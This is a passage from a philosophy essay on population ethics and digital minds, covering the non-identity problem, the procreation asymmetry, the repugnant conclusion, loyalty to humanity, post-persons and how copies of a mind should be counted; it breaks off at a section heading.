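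Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about climate change. If our duties were only to existing people, we would have no moral reason to protect future generations from a hotter climate. We might even have a moral reason not to, if protecting them required any sacrifice from the present generation. As it stands, this is an objection to presentism. A necessitarian can care about everyone who will live in the hotter climate, provided that the same people will be born whatever we do. Derek Parfit argued that different people will be born depending on what we do.

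### A policy that changes who is born

Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if their parents had conceived a month later, the child would almost certainly have been a different person. A large enough policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations nearly everyone born is someone who would not have existed without it. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

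Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, but much better for the trillions who will live two or more centuries from now. An example with invented numbers shows why this causes trouble. In the example, each life has a welfare score, any life scoring above zero is worth living, and there will be a trillion later people.

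| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 80 each | 79 each |
| 1 trillion later people | 40 each | 90 each |

If the same trillion people would be born either way, the policy would take 8 billion points from people alive now and give later people 50 trillion. A necessitarian would count both groups and support the policy.

But the policy changes who is born. The people who would score 40 without it would not score 90 with it, because they would never exist. The only people who exist either way are the 8 billion alive now, and each of them loses a point. Here is how each view judges the policy:

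| View | If the same people are born | If different people are born |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Against | Against |
| Necessitarianism | For | Against |
| Actualism | For | For if we adopt it, against if we don't |
| Adding up everyone's welfare | For | For |

In Parfit's version of the non-identity problem, a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves everyone afterwards with much worse lives. Nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because those later people would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Parfit still thought that such a large fall in the quality of life must give us some reason not to use them up.

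The problem makes Shulman and Bostrom's climate example difficult for necessitarians too. It also counts against the more general principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, since rejecting the carbon policy is worse for nobody. Actualism gives no usable advice, because whichever option we choose turns out to have been the better one. In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) identify another fault in theories on which the rightness of an act can depend on whether the agent performs it. When wrong options are also available, these theories can require people to create happy people, even if doing so makes them worse off themselves.

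Some philosophers think that a person-affecting view can survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out a reply by Melinda Roberts, who points out that before we choose, any particular future person is extremely unlikely to be born under either option. If the chance is one in 10³⁰ both ways, that person's expected wellbeing is 90 × 10⁻³⁰ points with the policy and 40 × 10⁻³⁰ without it, so the policy gives them better prospects. This reply may work for children, because chance largely determines which child is conceived, but it works less well for digital minds. A company that chooses between two designs for a digital mind knows which program it will run, and the other has no chance of running.

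Other philosophers try to explain the wrong by the agent's attitudes or character, so they do not need to identify a victim. Bramble, who denies that the number of happy lives matters in itself, takes this approach.

Necessitarianism has another defect, which is especially awkward when the view is applied to digital minds. Suppose a film studio can run a simulated actor in comfort, run the same actor in pain and save a little electricity, or not run the actor. The actor's existence depends on the choice, so a necessitarian has to ignore the actor's welfare and rank pain above comfort because it saves electricity. If the studio had to run the actor, the actor's welfare would count and the necessitarian would rank comfort above pain. It is hard to see how the option of not running the actor could make the actor's pain unimportant. Greaves gives an abstract case with the same structure.

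### Reasons against misery but not for happiness

Most people would say that the studio has a strong reason not to run the actor in pain, and many would say it has no reason to run the actor merely because the actor would be happy. These beliefs reflect the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong reason not to create lives that are not worth living, but no reason to create lives just because they would be worth living.

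Everyday judgements seem to fit this view. The philosopher John Broome observed that when we value safer roads, we count the people whose lives are saved but ignore the children and grandchildren they will have, even though the descendants' total welfare will be far greater.

The asymmetry is hard to explain, however. If the happy child's welfare gives us no reason because the child does not exist yet, the miserable child's suffering should give us none either. Narveson answered in 1967 that people break a duty to make others happy, or not to make them miserable, only if they have failed somebody. Parents who have a miserable child have failed that child, but a couple with no children have no child they failed to make happy. Thornley describes a related idea, that a person nobody created cannot complain, but considers it incomplete because it does not tell us what to do when we could create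 several people or when creating someone would affect people who already exist.

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, gives a much fuller defence, which starts from promises. You have no reason to promise to walk a neighbour's dog just because you would be able to keep the promise. But if you know you will be away, you have a reason not to make it. Likewise, a climber who has no working oxygen mask has a reason not to attempt Everest, but owning a mask is not a reason to go. Frick thinks that creating people is similar, and proposes this rule:

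*I have a reason to (if I create a person, make sure that the person's life is worth living).*

The reason applies to everything inside the brackets, so you can comply by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. You fail only if you create someone with a bad life. Frick puts the "if" inside the brackets because a reason that arose only once the person existed would come too late to count against creating them.

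Frick bases the rule on the view that welfare matters because people matter. On this view, we want welfare for the sake of the people who have it, so if a person never exists, there is nobody for whose sake to want it. If we instead valued people only as places for welfare to occur, it would make sense to create more people to get more welfare, just as someone who valued only honey would want more hives. Frick can therefore accept Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person and still deny that this is a reason to create anyone.

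Frick adds that if we are going to create somebody, we have a reason to create the person whose life would go better. Unlike necessitarianism, his view therefore gives the intuitive answer in the carbon example, favouring a trillion people at 90 over a different trillion at 40. It does not imply that either outcome is better than having no later people at all.

Even this defence may give the objector only limited help. Frick mentions a weaker asymmetry, on which we are neutral about creating good lives only up to a certain level. Super-beneficiaries might have lives far above that level, which would give us a reason to create them.

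### Whether happiness can count in the same way

Critics have attacked both Frick's analogy and his argument. Aaron (2022) argues that creating people is not relevantly like making promises. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticize the account, though they consider it more plausible than its predecessors.

*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a forum post by the same philosopher as *Puzzles for Everyone*, raises a more basic objection. Frick accepts that we can have a reason to avoid a world in which someone would be miserable, even though that person does not exist in our world. The critic asks why we can't also have a reason to bring about a world in which someone would be happy. Frick answers that if we never create her, there is nobody whose missing happiness we should regret. The critic replies that if we never create a miserable person,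 there is likewise nobody whose missing misery we should be glad about, yet no one would conclude that it is fine to create miserable people.

This is a serious problem for Frick because he admits that his rule is lopsided. He says he would be begging the question if he did not first show, on independent grounds, that happy lives give us no reason to create them. The argument about regret was supposed to show this, but it seems to work just as well in reverse. Frick also says the disagreement is too fundamental for him to offer a knock-down argument against people who reject the asymmetry. An objector therefore cannot use his theory to show that Bostrom is mistaken, though someone who already finds the asymmetry obvious can use it to hold that view consistently.

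The critic also objects that if people are like promises, their existence is at best neutral, because breaking a promise is bad but keeping one is merely neutral. Frick could fairly answer that he thinks we have reason to want people's lives to go as well as possible once they exist. He also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with a moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, so he can still think a flourishing civilisation is better than an empty galaxy. But on his view, the happiness of future people would not by itself give us a reason to keep humanity going.

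Frick and the critic also disagree about how to choose between possible people. A digital pet might have the best life its design allows, while a digital scholar has a much richer life that falls slightly short of its potential. If we judge each life against its own potential, the pet is the better choice. Frick avoids this conclusion by saying that we should want lives to go well in an absolute sense. The critic replies that this is an odd thing to want for the pet's own sake, since nobody feels sorry for a happy chicken because it isn't living a human life.

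### Adding up welfare instead

Impersonal views can avoid these difficulties by treating happiness and misery alike. The simplest is the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare. It supports the carbon policy no matter who is born, and it implies that creating happy digital minds is good.

Broome also argues against one way of being neutral about new lives. Suppose that adding a mind with a welfare of 5 leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and so does adding the same mind with a welfare of 100. The two results must then be equally good, which is plainly false. We could avoid this conclusion by denying that worlds with different people in them can be compared at all, but then, as Greaves points out, we could not say that it would be worse to add a person whose arrival turned everyone else's life from bliss to hell.

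The drawback of the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However good the lives in one population are, the view ranks a large enough population of lives barely worth living above it. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 90 each have a total of 900 billion, but a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of one trillion, so the second population ranks higher. People might actually face this choice when deciding which digital minds to run, if dull minds with barely worthwhile lives needed little enough computing power.

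Counting only welfare above some critical level avoids this. If the level is 10, each life at 1 counts as −9, and the population of a trillion is far worse than the population of ten billion. But then adding 1,000 people with modestly good lives at 5 subtracts 5,000 points, while adding ten people in torment, at −100 each, subtracts only 1,100, so it would be better to add the people in torment. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

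Trade-offs like these seem unavoidable. Several philosophers have drawn up short lists of conditions that most people find compelling, and proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy every condition on the list. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion as the least bad option and consider our intuitions about enormous populations unreliable. Greaves notes that similar proofs apply to what we ought to choose, so refusing to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem.

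The repugnant conclusion is in any case a weak argument against Bostrom's future, because the 10⁵⁸ lives in it are rich and happy. If each has a welfare of 90 and the critical level is 10, each still adds 80. Someone could deny that so many good lives would be worth vastly more than a few billion by adopting a "variable value" theory, on which each extra person adds less as the population grows and the total value never exceeds a ceiling. That would break Bostrom's requirement that value adds up across people. But the standard version of this theory also leads to the sadistic conclusion, and it does not make the first few billion happy digital minds worthless.

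### Creating minds and treating them well

That digital minds "do not exist yet" is at best a reason for thinking that nobody has to create them. The objection concludes that the computation has no value that should concern us, which also covers how we treat digital minds that will exist anyway. The main views give different answers to the two questions. (The table leaves out actualism, whose answers can depend on what we choose.)

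| View | Reason to create happy minds? | Reason not to create miserable ones? | Reason to treat well those who will exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | No | No | Only once they exist |
| Necessitarianism | No | No | Yes |
| Frick's asymmetry | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total view | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications of person-affecting views no longer apply once the minds exist, as in the simulated town that is already running. Someone who wants to disregard the town's residents because they are not human needs a different argument.

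If Shiller's forecast is right, many digital minds will exist whatever any one of us does. If they turn out to be conscious, a parliament that writes rules for them is mostly deciding how they will live. But the non-identity problem returns, because a law requiring good working conditions for digital clerks might lead companies to build different clerks. A necessitarian could then find no clerk whom the law would help. Frick can support the law because he can say that if companies are going to create clerks, they should create ones whose lives go better. He can say this without thinking that anyone should fill galaxies with them.

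Supporters of the asymmetry also have much to worry about in Bostrom's figures. If one in a billion of the 10⁵⁸ lives were miserable, that would be 10⁴⁹ miserable lives. Shulman and Bostrom say that on such a view we should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating minds with enormous suffering. Someone who believed that happy lives gave us no reason to create them might well conclude that it would be best to run no minds at all. Frick argues that the asymmetry does not commit its supporters to opposing procreation in general, but a civilisation that is certain to create 10⁴⁹ miserable lives is in a different position from a parent who takes a small risk with one child.

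Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version of this view in which happy lives are not worth creating for their own sake but can offset miserable ones, and we must keep the total welfare of the future above zero. If some miserable minds were unavoidable, we could then have a very strong reason to create happy ones. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan with this one qualification could therefore want astronomical numbers of happy digital minds.

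Less strict views can lead to the same conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that many people who reject a strict person-affecting view might still give existing people extra weight. Even if each existing person counted a million times as much as a possible one, Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible lives would count as much as 10⁵² existing ones.

Someone can take the welfare of digital minds seriously and still argue against creating them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason not to create beings with much stronger moral claims than ours, because we might then have to give up our resources to them. Shulman and Bostrom think that, on a strict person-affecting view, this reason would apply only to losses for humans who already exist. The decision to create digital minds would probably change which humans were born later, so any later humans who lost resources to those minds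 would probably owe their existence to that decision.

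## Caring about successors and favouring one's own kind

People care about what happens after they die. If digital minds could carry on what people value now, people alive today would have a stake in them even if they never became digital themselves. But many people also care about humanity in particular, and they may see this as a reason to create few digital minds or none.

### The last generation

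Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. That is what he means by "afterlife"; he does not believe that anyone survives death.

Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed to learn this, and many would lose interest in what they now do. Few would be indifferent on the grounds that they would not live to see it, and few would start weighing the good and bad consequences, even though the asteroid would end torture as well as love. A scientist might stop looking for a cure for cancer, since the cure may be decades away and its main value lies in helping many people over a long time. Yet scientists already do this work knowing that they may die before anyone finds the cure.

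The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving friends and children, which might be enough to explain the dismay. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. No one has to die early, but people sink into apathy and despair. Scheffler finds this plausible, and his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. Nobody treats the fact that everyone now alive will die as an emergency, so if he is right, the absence of unborn strangers would in some respects trouble us more than our own deaths and those of everyone we know.

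Scheffler argues that self-interest does not explain the despair. The last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age, but he thinks people would still see the situation as a catastrophe if robots were certain to keep them comfortable. He also thinks they would refuse a drug that made them falsely believe in future generations, because they want their work to be worth doing, not merely to feel that it is. He admits that his conjecture is speculative and has exceptions. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably still matter a good deal. Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on the lectures, doubted that people would lose confidence in as many things as he thinks. Frankfurt argued that the loss might not affect things we value for their own sake.

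If Scheffler is even partly right, premise 2 of the objection, that present people would gain nothing, is even harder to defend, because successors would make some of our present projects worth pursuing even if we never met them. But the cancer researcher's project needs only generations of future patients, which is far fewer than 10⁵⁸ lives. A few billion successors, living for a few thousand years, would probably be enough for nearly everyone's projects. The argument therefore gives present people a reason to want humanity to have a future, but hardly any reason to want it to fill a galaxy.

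### Whether digital successors would do

In a note to the lectures, Scheffler asks whether the successors have to be human. He imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons is about to appear on Earth. If we mainly want somebody to share our values and continue our traditions, the new species might do just as well, and humans who had abandoned those values would not help. Scheffler thinks we do hope that our values and traditions will continue, but that humanity's survival also matters to us for other reasons. The new species might be some consolation, depending on what its members were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts we would think them as good as human successors.

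His doubt partly concerns what he calls a personalised relation to the future. People who leave behind friends, a nation or a tradition can think of the future as a party they had to leave early. Without such ties, the future is more like a party full of strangers, and he suspects a new species would seem like strangers.

Digital minds would be more likely to matter to people alive today than a species with no connection to humans. An emulation of the violinist's favourite pupil would remember the violinist and might go on playing the same sonatas. An artificial mathematician could learn from human teachers and finish their proofs. The lack of a genetic connection need not matter, since Scheffler says the ties he has in mind are not limited to biological descendants. On his account, a shared history and culture could create much of the attachment people feel to their successors.

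The features that matter in a successor also depend on the project. Digital minds do not get tumours, so they could not benefit from the cancer researcher's work, however much they loved human culture. They might be excellent successors for the mathematician even if they felt nothing. A composer who hopes to move people needs listeners who have experiences, and a family that hopes its restaurant will stay open needs customers who eat.

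### Williams's human point of view

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defended our attachment to humanity, arguing that humans can matter more to us without mattering more to the universe. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out and defends his argument. Critics compare favouring humans with racism, and say that what should count is some property such as rationality or the capacity to feel. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human counts too, since it also matters to us. If they count because a universe containing them is simply better, the critic is relying on a cosmic point of view, which Williams thought did not exist.

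Williams imagined aliens who were cleverer and better than us, and who concluded that the world would improve if they removed our prejudices or got rid of us. He thought humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a more powerful one. He knew how much lying and violence people had excused by appealing to such loyalties, but did not think this discredited all of them.

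Peter Singer disagreed. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery. If one did, though, he thought we should side with what is right rather than with our tribe. Julian Savulescu accepted resistance out of self-interest, but thought we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether morality could justify resistance.

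Savulescu also argued that species cannot be what we care about, because we probably would not be very bothered to discover that half the people we know were made of silicon. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species is unimportant, since our silicon neighbours would still be human in the ordinary sense of the word. If so, loyalty to humanity need not exclude every digital mind. An emulation who remembered growing up in Leeds and still supported its football team might count as one of us, while an artificial mathematician might not.

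Williams's argument can support putting humans first when interests conflict, but it does not show that we have no reason to care about digital minds. A woman loyal to her family can still think it terrible that her neighbour is in pain. Williams himself thought human sympathy could properly extend to other animals, and Grau says that being human can matter morally even if some nonhumans have equal or higher moral status.

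### Beings whose claims outweigh ours

The danger for humans may be that digital minds would matter too much morally. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, argues against creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. He is mainly concerned with enhanced humans, but Shulman and Bostrom also discuss digital minds with such a status, which they call super-patients.

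Agar argues by extrapolation that there could be post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons. A rock has no moral status, a sheep has some and a person has more. Mental abilities could rise far above ours, so it would be surprising if moral status stopped rising at our level. Agar expects that we cannot say what would qualify a being for the higher status, because beings who lack a mental ability usually cannot fully understand it. He calls the argument moderately strong, which seems generous given that he extrapolates from only three cases.

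Agar then argues that humans already sacrifice beings with lower status for their own benefit, for example in lethal experiments on monkeys. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us in the same way. He assumes that they would be scrupulously moral, so their victims could complain only about the people who had chosen to create them. He does not expect humans to get much in return. Researchers use monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but nobody would give a monkey an expensive new treatment while human patients were waiting. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, he concludes that we should not take the risk.

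Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, rejects this conclusion, although he is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible. Agar himself allows that technology might bring enough abundance to meet everybody's interests at once. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's argument is biased in favour of mere persons. This seems fair, because if post-persons matter more than we do, it is odd that their good lives should count for so little when we decide whether to create them. Agar can reply, with Narveson, that nobody has to create happy beings, but then his argument will convince only people who already accept that.

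Post-persons resemble the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose. Suppose a loaf of bread is worth one unit of welfare to a villager and 100 to the monster. If the monster gets all 50 of the village's loaves, the total is 5,000 units instead of 50, so a utilitarian has to let the villagers go without. This follows from how much more the monster benefits from the bread, even if its moral status is no higher than the villagers'.

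Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough population could contain as much well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become utility monsters through their numbers and in several other ways. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. The problem also arises for people who aren't utilitarians. If the state paid every mind an equal basic income, and digital minds kept copying themselves, each payment might fall below what a human needs to live. If every mind had one vote, the digital majority would control taxes and property law.

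Nozick thought it absurd that the monster should get everything, and concluded that utilitarianism was mistaken. Agar thinks that the stronger claims of post-persons would be valid, and concludes that we should not create anyone who could make them. His argument works only if the new minds would matter, so an objector who uses it cannot also claim that the computation would be good for no one. If Nozick is right, creating a monster might still be dangerous, but we would not owe it everything we have.

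### Silicon and skin colour

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose two principles about beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experiences:

- Substrate non-discrimination: such beings have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: such beings have the same moral status, however they came into existence.

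The authors compare rejecting the principle about substrate to racism, because they think the difference between silicon and carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. They support the principle about origins by pointing out that many people once thought bloodline or caste affected moral status. Today even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. Neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious, so Lerchner could accept both and still deny that they apply to any digital mind.

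In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) had already called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism. But he also held that the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and that we ought not to create beings we expect to harm those interests. This is close to Agar's conclusion, but it doesn't require anyone to have a higher moral status. A person can therefore reject prejudice against artificial minds and still oppose creating ones that would displace humans.

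Williams thought favouring humans worked differently from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually make false claims, for example about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans seldom give a reason beyond "it's a human being". Savulescu replied that a racist could treat race as a basic reason too. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they have to work. That is a fair reading, but a racist who stopped making excuses would be no less racist. Williams also admitted that the difference does not rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice.

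Shulman and Bostrom take the comparison with racism seriously, but think that some unequal treatment could be fair. Some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, so we might owe them different things. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely limit how many babies people made, so similar limits on digital minds need not be prejudiced. Likewise, we would not let a politician win an election by making a million copies of himself to vote for him.

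Another possible defence is that it is acceptable to favour members of one's own community, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this principle could favour a digital colleague over a human stranger on the other side of the world.

The two principles concern moral status, and someone can respect them while favouring particular people. A father can feed his own daughter first without thinking that the girl next door has lower moral status. If loyalty to humanity is like this, Williams's view is compatible with the principles. It conflicts with them only if loyalty means that an emulation's interests count for less in their own right.

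### Bowing out

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing us. He regarded them as humanity's "mind children" and thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute.

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks of digital minds as our descendants, because people will make and teach them. He expects digital cultures to dominate the world, but sees no reason why they would soon exterminate humans, since industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. He notes that we already accept biological descendants who will not share all our values, and asks why we should be pickier about digital ones.

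One reason to care more about biological descendants than about digital minds is that the descendants will at least have human emotions, while digital minds could want almost anything. A hunter-gatherer who saw a modern city would find most of it baffling, but would recognise families, friendship and grief. They might find nothing to care about in a world of machines that loved cleaning empty houses.

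In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) condemns the wish to replace biological humans with digital beings, whether by uploading people or by building independent AI systems to take over. Torres thinks an upload would be somebody else, so even people who uploaded themselves would not survive. Torres uses the word "eugenics" to compare the project with twentieth-century attempts to make some human groups dominant over others, but argues that in this case a new species would rule.

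Torres argues that such views are popular in Silicon Valley, citing the technology critic Jaron Lanier. Lanier reports meeting many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humans, and says that some of them do not want children for fear of becoming attached to the biological world. Torres also describes a 2025 symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". These anecdotes suggest that critics did not invent the view, but they do not show how common it is.

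Bostrom compares prejudice against silicon minds with racism, and Torres compares enthusiasm for them with eugenics. Both comparisons could be right, since it might be wrong both to ignore an emulation's pain and to plan the end of humanity.

Even if digital minds have value, it doesn't follow that they should displace people. Parents can believe that other people's children matter as much as their own without believing that a larger family may take their house. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist and humans are no longer useful, we should hand over everything and let humanity perish. Many other moral theories would permit people to give away what they own but not require it, and would forbid others to take it.

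Leaving the Solar System to biological humans would use only one of the 10²⁰ stars in Bostrom's future, so there seems to be room for both humans and digital minds. However, an equal share of his 10⁵⁸ digital lives is still 10³⁸ per star, compared with the 10¹⁶ biological lives he allowed for each inhabited planet, so someone who wanted only the largest possible total would want the Sun too. The conclusion that digital minds should replace humans requires that single aim, not just the belief that digital lives are valuable.

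Replacement might also happen peacefully. Suppose people gradually stopped having children, and the last humans died comfortably of old age while digital minds took over the universities and orchestras. Moravec would welcome this outcome. Scheffler would probably find some consolation in it but still regret the end of humanity. That regret gives people who share it a reason to want humans to continue, but not a reason to think the successors' lives would be worthless.

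### Caring as insurance

Humans might also want to protect digital minds out of self-interest. The forum reader who argued that a norm of caring about sentient beings is useful to humans mentioned sympathy and reciprocity as motives. Reciprocity can be indirect, as when strangers treat you well because you have treated others well. If the norm covers everyone who can feel, it will cover humans even after they have lost their power.

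Humans would need this insurance most in a world like Agar's, where other beings are stronger, but it would work only if those beings followed the norm too. The reader thinks that powerful agents have an interest in caring about weaker ones, but does not explain why. If digital minds cared about humans only while humans were useful to them, the norm would not protect humans when they most needed it.

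Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold protections for humans. They compare this with protecting minorities whose needs are expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They also ask whether it would be wrong to design minds to agree to such an arrangement. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents engineered that respect into their children's genes.

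The reader's limit on the norm, that it must not take everything humans have, makes sense from self-interest, since nobody would pay everything they own for insurance. But self-interest also gives us little reason to help minds that can never affect us. Humans may gain nothing by pressing the key that would spare the simulated town its pain, so if they should press it, the reason has to be the residents' pain.

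## From operations to welfare: what to count

Even if the happiness and pain of simulated people matter for those people's own sake, a computer twice as large would not necessarily hold twice as much of what matters. Bostrom got from 10⁸⁵ operations to 10⁵⁸ happy lives by assuming several other numbers, some of which depend on ethics as well as engineering.

### The steps

A number of operations becomes an amount of welfare in five steps:

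1. Start with the operations available, *N*.
2. Multiply by the share spent on running minds, *s*.
3. Divide by the operations one mind needs for a year of its own experience, *c*.
4. The result is the total subjective time, in years.
5. Multiply by the average welfare of a subjective year, *w*, which is negative if the years are bad on balance.

In one line:

total welfare = (*N* × *s* / *c*) × *w*

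Bostrom's 2014 figures are *N* = 10⁸⁵, *s* = 1 and *c* ≈ 10²⁵, which give 10⁶⁰ happy years across his 10⁵⁸ lives. If a civilisation instead spent 1% of its operations on minds, there would be 10⁵⁸ subjective years. If an ordinary good year scores +1, and the minds spent three quarters of their time at +1 and one quarter at −4, the average would be −0.25 and the total −2.5 × 10⁵⁷. Doubling the number of stars would then double the harm.

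The formula also assumes that a subjective year counts the same no matter how fast it passes or whether another mind has an identical one.

### One computer, three uses

Take a computer that performs 10²⁰ operations per second, and emulations that each need 10¹⁸ to run at ordinary speed. The owner could run 100 different people, 100 identical copies of one person in identical surroundings, or one person at 100 times normal speed. Each choice produces 100 subjective years in a calendar year. If every subjective year is equally happy and worth 1, the totals depend on the rule for adding them up:

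| Rule | 100 different minds | 100 identical copies | One mind at 100 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all subjective time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count identical experiences once | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Give each further copy half the value of the one before | 100 | just under 2 | 100 |
| Add up clock time | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively favour adding up all subjective time. On their view, running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and running it in half the time changes neither the amount nor the quality. Someone with a person-affecting view could also favour a fast mind if it were an upload of somebody alive today.

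The choice has practical consequences because copies of one person would probably be cheaper than emulations of different people. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that 100 copies need only one brain scan, and that engineers could focus on making a single emulation run efficiently. Anyone who values copies as much as different people therefore has a reason to find the happy person who is cheapest to emulate and run only copies of that person.

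### Whether a second copy adds anything

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is only one "Unification". He leaves open whether there would be one person or two.

He defends Duplication with an example about pain. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to object to making it. It seems far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else.

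The universe may also be infinite. If it is, then on current physics every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever we do. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure, since every experience exists already. Unification would also undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 K when it is 2.7 K. We can trust our reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences count only once, the wrong readings are about as common as the right ones.

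Bostrom found one philosopher who disagreed, Arnold Zuboff. He imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains, piece by piece, across an operating table. If you are one of the brains, you don't cross the table at any one moment, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there could have been two matching streams of experience throughout, and that the swap gives no reason to doubt this.

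Even if there are two experiences, the second may have no value. Kent imagines Alice, who is dying at 21. Her emulation could live out a happy life in an isolated computer, never observed by anyone outside. The programmers can run that life *N* times or run the lives of *N* different people, either in parallel or one after another. Kent sees no reason why the timing should matter. He describes two intuitions against repeating Alice's life. "Replication futility" is the view that running her life again adds nothing, since the universe already contains it. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker view that *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people.

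Kent is drawn to the weaker view. He finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people, even though nobody would tire of Alices as we tire of oranges. The eleventh orange is worth less to us than the first because we have already eaten ten, but nobody meets the Alices and no Alice remembers the others. It may also seem unfair to give Alice every life and other people none. Kent reads Parfit as leaning towards futility, because Parfit thought being duplicated was about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years to be lived.

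Bostrom's examples are also a problem for replication futility. In an infinite universe somebody has already lived Alice's life, so even her first emulation would add nothing. And if a second happy Alice is worthless, it is hard to see why a second Alice in agony should be bad. Counting copies of misery but not copies of happiness would need its own defence, as the procreation asymmetry does. Replication inferiority is easier to defend, especially if it is based on the value of variety and not on the copies' welfare.

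### Fractions of a mind

Even if copies count, we may not know how many there are. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in two by slicing every wire and component lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down a wire changes nothing, and moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other changes nothing important. He concludes that one mind becomes two when the insulation is added, because each half could then keep computing by itself if the other received different signals.

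But suppose the insulation lets signals through at random, often enough that the halves are only partly independent. There seems to be no exact amount of leakage at which a second mind suddenly appears, so Bostrom suggests that the number of identical experiences could be a fraction, such as 1.78. A computer with unreliable parts that happened to run the program correctly might likewise produce 0.85 of a mind. There would be less of the experience, but it would feel as vivid as usual.

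*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a forum post, describes a more sceptical "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience cannot matter because it is not well defined. If Bostrom is right, that conclusion doesn't follow, because an amount can vary continuously and still be well defined, as length is.

### How different lives have to be

Rules against counting copies are easy to get around with tiny changes. Kent imagines a run of Alice's life in which one spot in her visual field is briefly a slightly different shade. If an identical copy adds nothing, this near-copy can hardly add much. So anyone who discounts copies must also discount near-copies, which requires some measure of how different two lives are.

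It is unclear how far this idea extends. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's, and asks the same about cows and sheep. He warns against applying the idea to people alive today, because claiming that certain people are all alike can be a disguised way of dehumanising them. He suggests treating any two living people as different enough for each to count fully.

In a large enough future, though, near-copies may be unavoidable. Suppose the important differences between lives consisted of 20 features, each with 10 possible settings. There would be 10²⁰ kinds of life, and Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives would include an average of 10³⁸ of each. If extra lives of the same kind added nothing, the future would be worth only as much as 10²⁰ different lives, which is still a billion times the number of people who have ever lived. With 58 such features, every mind could have a different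 kind of life.

Variety also affects the repugnant conclusion. Kent notes that lives barely worth living might all be drab in much the same way, in which case a trillion of them might be worth far less than the sum of their individual values. This reduction does not apply to the utility monster, because it is a single being.

### Whether a faster mind gets more

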